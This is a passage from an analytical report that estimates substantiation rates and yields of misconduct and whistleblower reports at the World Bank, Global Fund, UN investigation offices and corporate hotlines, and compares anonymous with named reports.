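When INT concludes that a company has broken the rules, it can submit either a sanctions case or a negotiated settlement to the Office of Suspension and Debarment. The number of these submissions is the closest substitute for a count of confirmed cases.

In fiscal 2024 INT submitted 13 cases and 14 settlements, figures that Hogan Lovells also gives, and completed 61 investigations. The 27 submissions equal 44% of the completed investigations. In fiscal 2025 it submitted 19 cases and 20 settlements and completed 54 investigations, which gives 72%. Mayer Brown also gives the settlements as 19, which would make it 70%. The rise is more likely due to timing than to better work, since INT could complete an investigation in June and submit the case in July, in the next fiscal year. The two years together give 57% (66 ÷ 115).

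Even the 57% could be too high. In fiscal 2020 INT issued 29 final investigation reports but made 48 submissions (26 cases and 22 settlements). Some may have come from older investigations, but one investigation could also produce several submissions, for example if two companies had colluded on a bid. The 57% could also be too low, because it leaves out any cases in which INT confirmed wrongdoing but did not seek a sanction. Taking it at face value, the yield is about 0.7% (66 submissions ÷ 9,252 reports over the two years).

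The World Bank's Office of Suspension and Debarment reviews its investigators' findings, a check that OLAF's and the Global Fund's figures don't reflect. In fiscal 2025 the office reviewed 20 cases, issued 13 notices of sanctions proceedings, and sent several matters back to INT because the evidence was insufficient. So some of the submissions counted above as confirmed had not yet passed their first review outside INT.

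Most cases that do get through are not appealed. Of the 15 companies and individuals whose time to appeal ran out in fiscal 2025, 12 had not appealed. Over five years the average appeal rate was 21%. This is modest evidence that the findings are sound, though a company might also accept a sanction because fighting it would cost more than the contracts are worth.

Reports about the World Bank's own staff and corporate vendors, the companies that supply the Bank itself, are a small part of the total. INT assessed 114 of them in fiscal 2020, compared with 2,958 reports overall. It confirmed misconduct in six staff cases that year and closed eight vendor cases. Of the eight, INT confirmed one, found two unfounded and referred four to the procurement department for further review. The substantiation rate is 13% if all eight are counted, and 33% if only the three that INT confirmed or found unfounded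 are counted. With so few cases, how a body counts referrals can affect its substantiation rate as much as the quality of the reports it receives.

The World Bank's investigation times are not available for comparison. The durations in its *Sanctions System Data Companion* cover proceedings before the Sanctions Board, which begin after INT has finished and a company has contested the result.

### The two bodies compared

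| Stage | World Bank, fiscal 2025 | Global Fund, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 4,268 | 416 |
| Passed the first screening | 371 (8.7%) | not published |
| Average triage time | not published | 50 days |
| Investigations opened | 65 | 25 or 27 |
| Opening rate | 1.5% | 6.0% or 6.5% |
| Investigations closed | 54 | 27 or 29 |
| Confirmed cases | 39 submissions, as a substitute | 14 |
| Substantiation rate | about 57% over two years, from submissions | 52% |
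| Yield | about 0.7% over two years, from submissions | about 3% |
| Average investigation | not published | 14.8 months, or 33 to a draft for publication |
| Anonymous share of reports | not published | not published |

The World Bank and the Global Fund have similar substantiation rates, although the World Bank's figure is only a rough substitute. Their opening rates differ by a factor of four, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in yield.

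Part of the gap comes from what each body counts as an investigation. The World Bank's count covers INT's own investigations, while the Global Fund's also includes some led by implementers with capable oversight teams and monitored by the Inspector General. Of the Fund's 38 open cases at the end of 2025, 18 were led by implementers, as were 8 of the 14 cases confirmed that year. If about half of the newly opened cases were too, the Fund's own investigators opened only about 13, which would make their opening rate roughly 3%.

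This arrangement lets a small office handle more cases, but it relies on implementers to report their own failures candidly. The Inspector General found in 2024 that some had reported allegations late or not at all. In Ghana, two main grant holders had investigated allegations of sexual exploitation, abuse or harassment without telling the Global Fund, so the Fund could not check whether the victims were getting proper support.

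The World Bank may also have a higher threshold for opening an investigation. Its 29 final investigation reports of fiscal 2020 involved 70 contracts worth a total of US$974 million, or about US$14 million per contract. These are contract values, not amounts lost to fraud, so they can't be compared directly with the Global Fund's losses. Still, some of the Global Fund's confirmed cases are very small by that standard. Non-compliant spending in one group of cases across three countries totaled US$242,057.

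Finally, the two bodies probably receive different kinds of messages. Many of those sent to the World Bank may be grievances unrelated to fraud. The Global Fund's implementers have a duty to report, and they presumably know better than the general public what the office can investigate. In that case, the first screening would remove many more reports at the World Bank even if both bodies applied the same standards.

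### Who reports, and what is known about anonymous reports

The Global Fund distinguishes among reports from whistleblowers, its own Secretariat, implementers and in-country assurance partners, at least when it explains changes in the total. Some confirmed cases did not start with a tip. One implementer's internal auditors discovered that an employee in charge of stock had diverted malaria medicines worth US$237,000 over about two years. The Inspector General wants more detection of this kind and says the long-term ambition is to rely less on whistleblowers. The office has also lowered its target for awareness events from 15 in 2024 to 10 in 2025 and 6 in 2026, which might keep the number of reports down.

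For the World Bank, the published totals combine staff, bidders, officials and members of the public.

Neither body appears to publish how many anonymous reports it receives or what happens to them. The 52% and 57% are averages, so the rates for anonymous reports could be fairly close to them or much lower.

The Global Fund received 115 fewer reports in 2025 than in 2024. Whistleblowers and the Secretariat accounted for the fall, and most anonymous reports presumably come from whistleblowers. Yet the office opened 25 investigations, only one fewer than in 2024. Whistleblowers' reports may seldom lead to investigations, or the office may have room for only about 25 new cases a year and have turned away good reports in 2024. The published counts don't show which explanation is right.

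## The records of United Nations investigators

The UN has other investigations offices besides OIOS, including those of the refugee agency (UNHCR), the International Organization for Migration (IOM) and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). These three publish how many messages they sift out before they count a report, and some of the offices' results can be split into fraud, sexual misconduct and workplace complaints. Both kinds of data help answer questions that the European and World Bank figures leave open.

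### What OIOS does with its reports

OIOS describes its work in two annual reports. *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services on peace operations* (2026) covers peacekeeping and political missions in calendar 2025. The figures for all other work come from the companion report, which covers July 2024 to June 2025.

| | Peace operations, 2025 | All other work, 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
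| Reports received | 846 | 1,036 |
| Assigned for investigation | 316 (37%) | 241 (23%) |
| Referred or redirected | 292 (35%) | 508 (49%) |
| Filed for information | 198 (23%) | 250 (24%) |
| Still under review | 40 (5%) | 37 (4%) |
| Investigations completed | 421 | 235 |

The opening rates of 37% and 23% are many times OLAF's 4.4%. UN staff have a duty to report and mostly know what OIOS does, so a larger share of their reports presumably concerns something it can investigate. OIOS also investigates small matters, which in 2024/25 included a purchase order for $9,850 and a rent subsidy that a staff member had overclaimed by $7,128.

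OIOS dismissed about the same share of reports in both columns, just under a quarter. The columns differ in referrals, probably in part because the types of complaint differ. "Prohibited conduct", the UN's term for discrimination, harassment and abuse of authority, featured in 25% of the complaints from peace operations but 44% of those from the rest of the Secretariat. Managers can convene panels of trained staff to look into such complaints, so OIOS doesn't have to investigate them itself.

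Reports are also increasing. In 2024 OIOS received 1,847 matters, opened 543 investigations (29%) and sent 761 back to management, according to the UN Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Internal oversight* (2025), a review of the office's budget for the General Assembly. OIOS expected 1,895 matters in 2025 but received 2,051, which the committee called a record. OIOS says it handles almost three times as many complaints as a few years ago. The committee has asked it more than once to find out why, but OIOS has not yet published an answer.

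### How many OIOS investigations confirm wrongdoing

OIOS does not publish a substantiation rate, but the documents it issues when investigations end allow a rough estimate. For its work outside peace operations, it issued 150 investigation reports, 65 closure notices and 20 advisories. It is safer to exclude the advisories, because they advise managers on matters such as weak controls, and some came out on the same day as an investigation report on the same office. If a closure notice means that OIOS did not confirm the allegation, it confirmed at most 150 of 215 cases, or 70%.

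OIOS lists the documents for peace operations by mission. The list contains 56 closure notices, 5 advisories and 22 "notes to file", which OIOS seems to count as closure notices in its other report. That leaves about 338 investigation reports, or 81% of all documents excluding advisories.

Both percentages are probably too high, because an investigation report does not necessarily confirm an allegation. In 2024/25, OIOS completed two investigations into retaliation against whistleblowers and classified neither as a closure, but only one led to a recommendation. Nine of the investigation reports on peace operations concern people OIOS had not identified, so it may have established that something happened but not who did it.

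The number of investigations also depends on how OIOS divides up its cases. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it looked into 1,413 irregular medical insurance claims by 57 members of the peacekeeping mission's staff and counted this as 57 investigations rather than one. It counted a separate investigation into three medical providers who had colluded with them, and 49 more investigations were still running. Without the 58 completed cases, the 81% would fall only to 78%, but the number of completed investigations would fall by 14%.

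### The missed targets

Investigations outside peace operations took 11.4 months on average, almost four months less than the year before. Some took much longer. The case about the $9,850 purchase order has a file number ending in 21, which appears to be the year of registration. If so, the case took at least two and a half years.

The UN Committee for Programme and Coordination, where member states review the UN's programme plans, discussed the investigators' 2024 performance in May 2025. Its *Draft report* (2025) mentions two targets of 80%, and OIOS missed both by a wide margin.

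One target was to complete 80% of investigations into sexual exploitation and abuse within six months, but OIOS completed 9% in that time. The committee's report does not define the other target, and records only that OIOS attributed the miss to an increase in complaints and kept the 80% figure for 2026. That target probably also concerns speed, since more complaints would slow investigations but would have no obvious effect on their quality.

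More complaints only partly explain the delays. OIOS told the audit committee that completion times had been falling since 2024 even as complaints rose. The six-month target also looks unrealistic for many cases of sexual exploitation. In two of the peacekeeping cases, women had become pregnant and investigators confirmed paternity by DNA analysis, which may not be possible within six months of a report. A delegation asked whether OIOS was considering a different time frame.

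Clearing a backlog makes it harder to meet a target for finishing investigations within six months, because every case older than that counts as a miss when OIOS closes it. In peace operations, OIOS completed 162 investigations into sexual exploitation and abuse in 2025 and opened 65, which was 48% fewer than in 2024. Most of the 162 must therefore have been opened before 2025, and the percentage finished within six months could stay low for 2025 even as the backlog shrinks.

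Staffing is the other constraint. OIOS assumes that an investigator has about five cases open at a time and completes six a year. At that rate the 543 investigations opened in 2024 would occupy about 90 investigators for a year. For 2026 OIOS expected 131 cases under the UN's regular budget and thought it could complete 96. The General Assembly had approved extra investigators after a review in 2023, but hiring restrictions kept most of the posts empty. A revised budget then proposed cutting the office's posts by 15.5%, according to the UN Independent Audit Advisory Committee.

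### What counts as a report at three agencies

The three agencies receive very different numbers of messages, but the numbers are much closer after screening. The figures come from UNHCR's *Oral update on the work of the Inspector General's Office* (2026), UNDP's *Annual report of the Office of Audit and Investigations* (2026) and, for IOM, a presentation by its oversight director, Bolkart, in *Report on the work of the Office of Internal Oversight*.

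| | UNHCR, 2025 | IOM, 2023/24 | UNDP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages received | 100,000 | 2,803 | 1,659 |
| Left after screening | 1,816 | 1,625 | 457 |
| Removed by screening | 98% | 42% | 72% |
| Investigations opened | 173 | not given | 95 |
| Opened ÷ messages | 0.17% | – | 5.7% |
| Opened ÷ left after screening | 9.5% | – | 21% |
| Investigations closed | 193 | 59 | 133 |
| Confirmed | not given | 25 or 28 | 57 |
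| Substantiation rate | by type only | 42% or 47% | 43% |

UNHCR receives 60 times as many messages as UNDP, but has four times as many reports left after screening. The screened reports are more useful for judging how much misconduct people allege, while the total messages are more useful for judging how much reading is required.

**UNHCR** found 2,282 complaints among its 100,000 messages and registered 1,816 of them as complaints of misconduct. Many of the other messages presumably came from refugees asking for help. UNHCR closed 37% of the 1,816 (about 670) after an intake assessment, almost four times as many as the nearly 10% it investigated itself. It referred nearly half because they fell outside the office's remit, and 5% were still open at the end of the year.

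The registered total fell by 14% from 2,123 in 2024, while UNHCR was restructuring and cutting staff. The Inspector General's Office lost 13 posts, and its budget for 2026 is 24% lower. It still closed a record 193 investigations, over 60% of them within six months.

**IOM** received 2,803 allegations, 45% more than the 1,931 of the year before. It sorted 1,625 of them by type and screened out the other 1,178 as void or outside the office's remit. The previous year it sorted 1,305. If it screened out the other 626, then screened-out allegations accounted for 552 of the 872 increase, or 63%. The number of allegations it sorted, a better measure of growth in its caseload, rose by about 25%.

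IOM closed 1,700 allegations as not warranting an investigation, but that figure probably includes most of the 1,178 messages it screened out as outside its remit. IOM started the year with 617 open cases, received 2,803 and closed 1,915, which leaves exactly the 1,505 it reported as open at the end, so the screened-out messages must be in the same count. If IOM closed all the screened-out messages that year, it dismissed only about 520 allegations that were within its remit.

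IOM closed 59 cases after an investigation. Of these, 31 were unsubstantiated, 25 went to the legal office with an investigation report and 3 went to other offices. The substantiation rate is 42% if only the 25 count as substantiated and 47% if the 3 count too. In the previous year IOM closed 99 investigations, and the rate was about 55%.

The number of completed investigations fell by 40% in a year when allegations rose by 45%. Of the 1,505 open cases, 1,306 were still at the intake stage, equal to more than five months of new allegations. IOM had increased the oversight office from 39 posts to 54, but 18 of them, a third, were vacant while initial screening became the office's main job.

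**UNDP** counts a message as a case only if it contains something UNDP can act on, which excludes spam, scams and general grievances. The summary of its annual report describes the 457 cases of 2025 as "new investigations", but most never became investigations. UNDP completed 424 preliminary assessments that year, including some left over from 2024, and 95 led to an investigation. The same applies to the 434 new cases in 2024, when 174 of 409 assessments led to an investigation (UNDP, 2025).

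The share of assessments that led to an investigation fell from 43% to 22% in a year. Workplace complaints (abuse of authority, harassment and discrimination) rose from 71 to 118 over the same period, and UNDP linked at least 13 of them to a reorganisation. These complaints can't explain the whole fall, because even if UNDP had investigated none of them, the share for the other assessments would have fallen from about 51% to about 30%.

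UNDP may have become stricter about which cases it investigates. In 2025 it referred 64 cases to its managers, up from 29, because they needed attention but probably wouldn't have met the threshold for misconduct. It also had fewer investigations open at the end of the year, 196, down from 234.

Stricter screening has not yet raised the substantiation rate, which was 46% in 2023 (84 of 184), 41% in 2024 (75 of 184) and 43% in 2025 (57 of 133). Many of the investigations closed in 2025 must have begun before the screening changed, since only 36% of them finished within UNDP's target of 270 working days, or a little over a year. Any effect should show up in 2026 or 2027.

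UNDP's findings against suppliers have held up well before its Vendor Review Committee, which decides whether to bar companies from UNDP contracts. The committee finished with 16 of the reports it received in 2025 and debarred 16 vendors. In 2024 it finished with four reports and sanctioned four vendors. Findings about staff are harder to judge, because 11 of the 15 reports that went to the legal office in 2025 were still under review at the end of the year.

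### Fraud, sexual misconduct and workplace complaints

UNDP's two annual reports give enough detail to compare types of allegation. The table compares the complaints UNDP received in 2023 and 2024 with the cases it confirmed in 2024 and 2025, because investigations often take about a year.

| UNDP | Received, 2023–24 | Confirmed, 2024–25 | Confirmed ÷ received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entitlement fraud | 30 | 18 | 60% |
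| Procurement fraud | 212 | 51 | 24% |
| Sexual misconduct | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Everything else | 554 | 51 | 9% |
| All types | 858 | 131 | 15% |

These yields are approximate, since the confirmed cases won't all have come from the complaints in the first column. Some error wouldn't erase the differences, except perhaps for sexual misconduct, where there are only 11 cases. UNDP's yield was 28% for the two kinds of fraud combined and 10% for the rest. A body that received only fraud complaints and applied UNDP's standards could therefore expect almost three times the yield of one that received none.

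Entitlement fraud means false claims for benefits such as rent subsidies, school fees or home leave. The employer already holds the claim and often the records that would contradict it. In one OIOS case, a staff member claimed home leave for a trip that didn't include his home country and for dependants who didn't travel. Somebody could check the claim against tickets and passports.

Entitlement cases may also have a high confirmation rate because of how they start. The rent subsidy case mentioned earlier began when another department spotted anomalies through its own monitoring and asked the staff member for documents, which he didn't provide. By the time such a case reaches an investigator, somebody has already done part of the work. A high confirmation rate for entitlement fraud is therefore weak evidence of how reliable tips about it are.

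Procurement fraud takes more work to investigate because suppliers hold some of the evidence. OIOS still opens investigations into reports of it about as often as into other reports. In peace operations, it assigned 14 of 40 procurement fraud reports for investigation (35%), compared with 37% of all reports. Elsewhere, it assigned 12 of 50 (24%), compared with 23% of all reports.

Confirmation rates for sexual misconduct are harder to compare because the agencies calculate them differently. UNDP closed 37 such cases in 2025 and confirmed 8, or 22%, but the 37 include complaints it closed without an investigation. UNHCR reports that it confirmed the allegations in 54% of its investigations into sexual harassment and 39% of those into sexual exploitation and abuse. These rates exclude complaints it chose not to investigate, so they would be higher than UNDP's even if both agencies received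 identical complaints.

The UNHCR rates also rest on small numbers. UNHCR finished 11 investigations into sexual harassment, so 54% probably means 6 cases. The 39% doesn't fit the 27 investigations into sexual exploitation and abuse that UNHCR completed itself, because 10 confirmed cases would be 37% and 11 would be 41%. It may also include the 69 investigations that UNHCR's partner organisations carried out into their own staff, as 37 of the combined 96 is 39%.

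UNHCR gives priority to complaints of sexual exploitation and abuse. It registered 205 of them, of which 24%, about 49, concerned its own personnel. It opened 21 investigations, or 43% of those 49. For all misconduct complaints the rate was 9.5%, or about 19% excluding the half that UNHCR referred elsewhere.

Workplace complaints seem to fail most often. In peace operations the closure notices whose titles name the type of misconduct include ten each for sexual exploitation and abuse, for fraud or procurement irregularities, and for prohibited conduct. OIOS completed far fewer investigations of the last type, so the closure rates differ a good deal:

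- sexual exploitation and abuse: 10 of 162, or 6%
- fraud: 10 of 133, or 8%
- prohibited conduct: 10 of 44, or 23%

The true shares may be higher, because another 20 closure notices have titles such as "misconduct by a staff member" and could belong to any of the three. The order is still plausible. Whether a manager's behaviour amounts to abuse of authority is often a matter of judgement, and the only evidence may be two people's accounts of the same meeting, so an honest complaint may not show misconduct.

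Member states disagree about which types of misconduct deserve the most attention. In the Committee for Programme and Coordination, one delegation complained that OIOS spent heavily on sexual harassment and too little on fraud and corruption, which cost member states money. The figures for peace operations don't support this. Of the investigations OIOS completed there in 2025, 6% involved sexual harassment and 32% involved fraud. The complaint makes more sense if the delegation was also thinking of sexual exploitation and abuse, which involves local people rather than colleagues and featured in 38% of investigations.

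### Anonymous reports in UN records

None of the four offices appears to publish how many of its reports are anonymous or what happens to the anonymous ones. UNDP comes closest by explaining that people can report anonymously through a web form in several languages or a telephone hotline, both run by an outside company. But UNDP's annual report does not break down the 1,659 messages by channel.

Anonymity probably hinders some types of investigation more than others. Sexual misconduct investigations usually depend on the victim, and most of the sexual misconduct cases that UNDP closed at the assessment stage in 2024 were closed because of problems with the victim's consent. UNHCR's 205 complaints of sexual exploitation and abuse include only those with an identified or identifiable victim, so the figure would exclude an anonymous message that a guard at a camp is abusing women if the message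 gave no names or location.

Fraud against the employer is different, because investigators can check the records no matter who sent the tip. If someone anonymously gave OIOS the names of the 57 people with irregular medical claims, an investigator could pull the 1,413 claims and check them with the hospitals. An anonymous report about a bullying manager could also be true, but the investigator would need someone willing to describe what happened.

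## Anonymous and named reports in hotline records

The international bodies covered so far do not appear to publish what happens to their anonymous reports. Companies with whistleblowing hotlines do record whether each reporter gave a name and how the case ended. NAVEX, an American company that sells hotline and case management software, holds a very large collection of these records. In 2025 its typical customer confirmed 34% of anonymous reports and 50% of named ones. Named reports are all those whose author the company knows, including confidential reports.

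### Where the NAVEX figures come from

Each year NAVEX publishes benchmarks based on the reports in its customers' systems, with identifying details removed. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 organisations with 77 million employees in total. About 82% of the reports came from North America, and retail and health care were the two largest industries. Each organisation decides for itself whether a report was true.

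NAVEX's sample includes only organisations that pay for a reporting system and received at least ten reports in the year. A company with 500 employees therefore needs at least two reports per 100 employees to be counted. This probably helps explain why organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees have the highest rate, at about three per 100. NAVEX also has a commercial interest in showing that hotlines work.

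Most of the benchmarks are medians. NAVEX calculates a figure for each organisation and publishes the middle one, so a company with 40 reports counts as much as one with 4,000.

| Median organisation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| Anonymous share of reports | 54% | 55% |
| Anonymous reporters who returned to the system | 26% | 31% |
| Substantiation rate, all reports | 46% | 44% |
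| Substantiation rate, named reports | 50% | 50% |
| Substantiation rate, anonymous reports | 34% | 34% |
| Days to close a case | 21 | 28 |

At the median rate, an organisation with 1,000 employees would receive 16 or 17 reports a year. But the middle half of organisations received between 0.71 and 4.36 reports per 100 employees, and the top tenth received more than 13.6. Part of this variation comes from how organisations count reports. Those that log only phone and web reports had a median of 1.06, while those that also log emails, letters and conversations had a median of 2.36.

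The 55% anonymous share also depends on the use of medians. NAVEX gives the anonymous share for each of 24 subjects, and weighting these by number of reports gives only about 28% for all 2.37 million reports. This is probably because the organisations with the most reports also log many conversations, which are hardly ever anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, put the anonymous share at 56% of all its cases. An organisation should therefore expect about half of its reports to be anonymous if it counts only those that come through a hotline, and perhaps a quarter if it counts all reports.

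Anonymous reports took only a few days longer to close than named ones. This is some evidence that companies look into anonymous reports, because cases they threw away should close sooner.

### What the substantiation rate leaves out

NAVEX calculates the share of reports that proved wholly or partly correct, out of all those that proved either correct or incorrect. It excludes reports that companies closed for "insufficient information". This matters when comparing anonymous and named reports because anonymous ones are presumably more likely to be closed for that reason.

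Suppose a company receives 100 anonymous and 100 named reports, and closes 30 of the anonymous ones and 10 of the named ones for lack of information. It confirms 24 of the remaining 70 anonymous reports and 45 of the remaining 90 named reports. The published rates would still be 34% and 50%, but the company would have confirmed only 24% of all the anonymous reports it received and 45% of the named ones. An anonymous report would then be about half as likely as a named one to lead to a confirmed case, rather than two-thirds as likely, as the published rates imply.

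An international body would dismiss most of the 40 vague reports at the desk check. The company figures are therefore a better guide to the gap between anonymous and named reports in its substantiation rate than in its yield. They are an imperfect guide to both, because companies investigate a far larger share of the reports they receive than OLAF or the World Bank does.

The 16-point gap is also less precise than it looks. An organisation needs only ten reports to be in the sample, so it may have just a few anonymous or named ones. With such small numbers, rates of one-half and one-third are very common, and the median across organisations tends to stay at one of them. The rate for named reports has been exactly 50% for three years, and the rate for anonymous reports was 33% or 34% from 2021 to 2025. NAVEX draws attention to this consistency, but some of it may be an effect of the small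 numbers.

### Different subjects

Anonymous reports could fail more often because they concern matters that are harder to prove. Subjects differ a good deal in this respect, as this selection from NAVEX's 2025 figures shows. The percentages are for all reports on each subject, not medians.

| Subject | Anonymous share | Substantiation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
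| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Misuse of assets, including theft | 21% | 74% |
| Accounting and auditing | 29% | 46% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |
| Bribery and corruption | 41% | 40% |
| Workplace civility | 43% | 48% |
| Human rights | 54% | 38% |

The subjects with the fewest anonymous reports tend to have the highest substantiation rates. Retaliation is the main exception, perhaps because it is hard to prove why a manager punished somebody.

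If companies had confirmed every report, anonymous or named, at the average rate for its subject, they would have confirmed about 49% of anonymous reports and 54% of named ones. By this rough test, which uses the full table of 24 subjects, the difference in subjects accounts for about five points of the 16-point gap.

Even five points may overstate the effect of subject. If anonymity itself makes a report harder to confirm, it lowers the average confirmation rate for subjects with many anonymous reports, and the test wrongly attributes that effect to the subject. But the test could also understate the effect of subject, because its categories are broad. "Other human resources" and "other business integrity" together cover almost half of all reports, and anonymous reports may concern the matters within them that are harder to confirm.

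Bribery is the subject closest to the work of the international bodies. The anonymous share of bribery reports rose from 24% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, but the substantiation rate was 40% in both years. If anonymous reports were 16 points less likely to be substantiated than named ones, the rise should have lowered the rate by about three points. That change is too small to detect in data where the rate for accounting reports fell from 61% to 46% in a single year while their anonymous share barely moved.

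### Phone calls, web forms and conversations

How a report arrives seems to matter more than its subject. The third column below gives the median rate at which organisations confirmed reports from each channel. The last column gives the rate we would expect if only anonymity mattered, with 34% of anonymous reports and 50% of named ones confirmed in every channel.

| Channel | Anonymous share | Substantiation rate | Expected from anonymity alone |
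|---|---|---|---|
| Phone hotline | 50% | 33% | 42% |
| Web form | 71% | 39% | 39% |
| Other, mostly in person | 3% | 60% | 50% |

Predictions based only on anonymity match the confirmation rate for web reports almost exactly but miss the other two rates by nine or ten percentage points. Web reports are anonymous more often than phone reports, yet companies confirm a larger share of them. Half of the phone reports are named, and if companies confirmed 50% of those, they would have to be confirming only about 16% of the anonymous ones. It is more likely that named phone reports also have a low confirmation rate.

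Reports in the "other" category reach the company through open-door conversations, emails, letters and managers who pass on a complaint. Someone who hears a complaint in person can ask questions immediately, and a manager may drop the weakest complaints without logging them. Both practices would raise the substantiation rate for reasons that have little to do with whether people give their names.

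Conversely, if confirmation rates depended only on the channel, companies would confirm about 38% of anonymous reports and 51% of named ones, which would account for most of the published gap. The calculation combines medians with totals, and like the one for subjects, it is weakened by using rates that already include any effect of anonymity. Still, it suggests that much of the gap could come from the difference between reporting in conversation and reporting in writing or by phone.

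Data from organisations that log only phone and web reports would help to settle whether the reporting channel explains the gap. If it does, these organisations should confirm anonymous and named reports at almost the same rate (37% and 36%). If their rate for anonymous reports were also 16 points lower, the channel could not be the reason. NAVEX does not appear to publish the two rates separately for these organisations.

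If an investigative body receives nearly all its reports in writing from strangers, its named reports would resemble the named web and phone reports in this data, not complaints made in person to a manager. The gap between its anonymous and named reports could then be much smaller than 16 points.

### Contact after the first message

NAVEX's *2025 Whistleblowing and Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025) attributes the gap to companies' ability to ask named reporters follow-up questions. *Effective Speak Up Arrangements* (Vandekerckhove, 2016), which studies reporting channels from their operators' point of view, lists anonymous concerns among the barriers to responding.

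NAVEX's software lets anonymous reporters return to their report without revealing who they are. In the median organisation, 31% did so at least once in 2025, the highest share in five years but below the 36% of 2019. The middle half of organisations had between 19% and 42%. These figures include people who came back only to check whether anything had happened, so the share who answered an investigator's question must be lower.

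So more than two-thirds of anonymous reporters never return, and the company has only their first message. If companies confirmed half of the reports from people who returned, the same share as for named reports, they would have to confirm about 27% of the rest to reach the overall 34%. That would be a large difference, but it can't be checked because the benchmark does not give a separate substantiation rate for people who returned.

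NAVEX wrote that as follow-up rose from 26% to 31%, the substantiation rate for anonymous reports also rose slightly. The published rate was 34% in both years, so any increase must have been less than a point. This does not count against the explanation, because even the large effect just described would have raised the rate by only about 1.2 points.

Even separate rates for reporters who return and those who don't would not prove that contact helps. Someone with documents and a strong case has more reason to come back than someone who was venting, so returning reporters' claims could hold up more often because they were stronger to begin with.

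### Detail and second-hand knowledge

The next explanation is that anonymous reports contain less detail. The vaguest reports are probably closed for insufficient information and left out of NAVEX's rates, so they can't explain much of the 16-point gap. Reports with some detail could still contribute to it, because an anonymous report might give enough information to check one invoice but not enough to find the other nine.

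Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. NAVEX supplied the data from its records, so the study is not independent of the benchmarks. The data covered each report's subject, the reporter's connection to the company, whether the reporter stayed anonymous and how much information the report contained. They also covered how the reporter had learned of the matter, whether managers were allegedly involved, how often managers opened the file, how long the review took and how it ended. The researchers could not read the reports, so they could measure how much information a reporter had supplied but not whether it made sense.

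About 55% of the reports concerned human resources issues, such as harassment and discrimination, and only 0.7% concerned accounting. Company data is therefore a limited substitute for data on reports to OLAF or the World Bank, which are mostly about money.

Stubben and Welch also found that companies with more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This fits the idea that reports let managers fix problems early. If most reports were noise, having more of them should have made no difference, and if they only reflected how much was going wrong, the companies with the most reports should have had the most lawsuits. The finding is only a correlation, however, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits.

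The two researchers looked separately at second-hand reports, which pass on what someone heard from others. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019), they wrote that managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate these than first-hand reports. If a company confirmed 30 out of 100 first-hand reports, it would confirm about 44 out of 100 second-hand ones. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) puts the difference at "nearly twice as likely". The two figures could describe the same result, because going from 30% to 44% nearly doubles the odds of confirmation.

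Second-hand reports held up better than first-hand ones, although they usually contained less information, according to Corporate Board Member's *When Lack Of A Red Flag Is A Red Flag*. The researchers' explanation is that people often file petty complaints for themselves but seldom for others. Someone with first-hand knowledge of a serious matter may also have taken part in it and be afraid to come forward. The amount of detail in a report is therefore a poor guide to its truth when reporters' motives differ.

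The subjects of the reports may again explain part of the difference. Radical Compliance's *Study* (2019) notes that second-hand reports were more often about accounting or business integrity. Companies generally confirm more business integrity reports than complaints about workplace conduct.

Going by these records, the second-hand stories that OIOS treats as anonymous deserve more credit than that label suggests.

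### Weaker claims

People might also choose anonymity because they are less sure of their facts or have something to hide. In that case the gap would come from the claims themselves, and better follow-up would not close it.

The company data give some reason to doubt this as a general rule. In 2025 the median anonymous share was 58% among employees but 45% among third parties such as customers and suppliers. NAVEX thinks that people who depend less on the organisation for a job are more willing to give their names, so fear is probably a common motive for anonymity. Yet over the last three years the median organisation confirmed between 43% and 45% of employees' reports, compared with 33% of those from third parties. Knowing the organisation well seems to affect a report's accuracy more than giving a name does.

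Some named reports are also weak. Stubben and Welch note that an employee about to lose their job might file a frivolous complaint to gain legal protection as a whistleblower. This tactic works only if the employer can find out who filed the complaint.

Weaker claims may still be part of the explanation. But substantiation rates also depend on managers' judgments, and managers may be harder to convince when they don't know who is making the accusation. *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on second-hand reports in which managers suspected first-hand reporters of self-interest. Managers may have similar suspicions about anonymous reporters, and hotline records can't distinguish a false report from a true one that a manager didn't believe.

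### Working back from confirmed frauds

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, starts with cases of fraud against employers that its members have investigated and asks how each one came to light. The latest edition of its report, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, or about 1,030 cases, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). The share was the same in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024). Internal audit, the next most common method, exposed a little over a third as many, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, according to Porte Brown's summary, *New Report Sheds Light on Recent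 Fraud Trends*.

These figures show that tips are the main way companies discover fraud, but not how often tips are right, because the sample leaves out tips that didn't uncover a fraud. A company could receive 50 false tips for every true one and still find 43% of its frauds through tips.

The ACFE's 2014 edition counted anonymous sources separately. They supplied 14.6% of the tips that exposed a fraud, according to Penn State's *Whistleblower Anonymity and Protection*, a page of course material. To compare their success rate with that of other tips, we also need to know what share of all fraud tips are anonymous. One candidate is NAVEX's 2025 figure for accounting reports, 29%. If it applied here, an anonymous tip would be about 40% as likely to expose a fraud as a tip from a known source.

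The 40% figure is lower than the two-thirds implied by NAVEX's rates, as we would expect, because it includes the vague reports. But the calculation combines two numbers that are 11 years apart and come from different groups of organisations, and some of the "employees" in the ACFE's data may have first written anonymously and identified themselves later. The figure is therefore only weak evidence of a gap, and is little help in estimating its size.

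## Experiments on how anonymous reports are judged and who makes them

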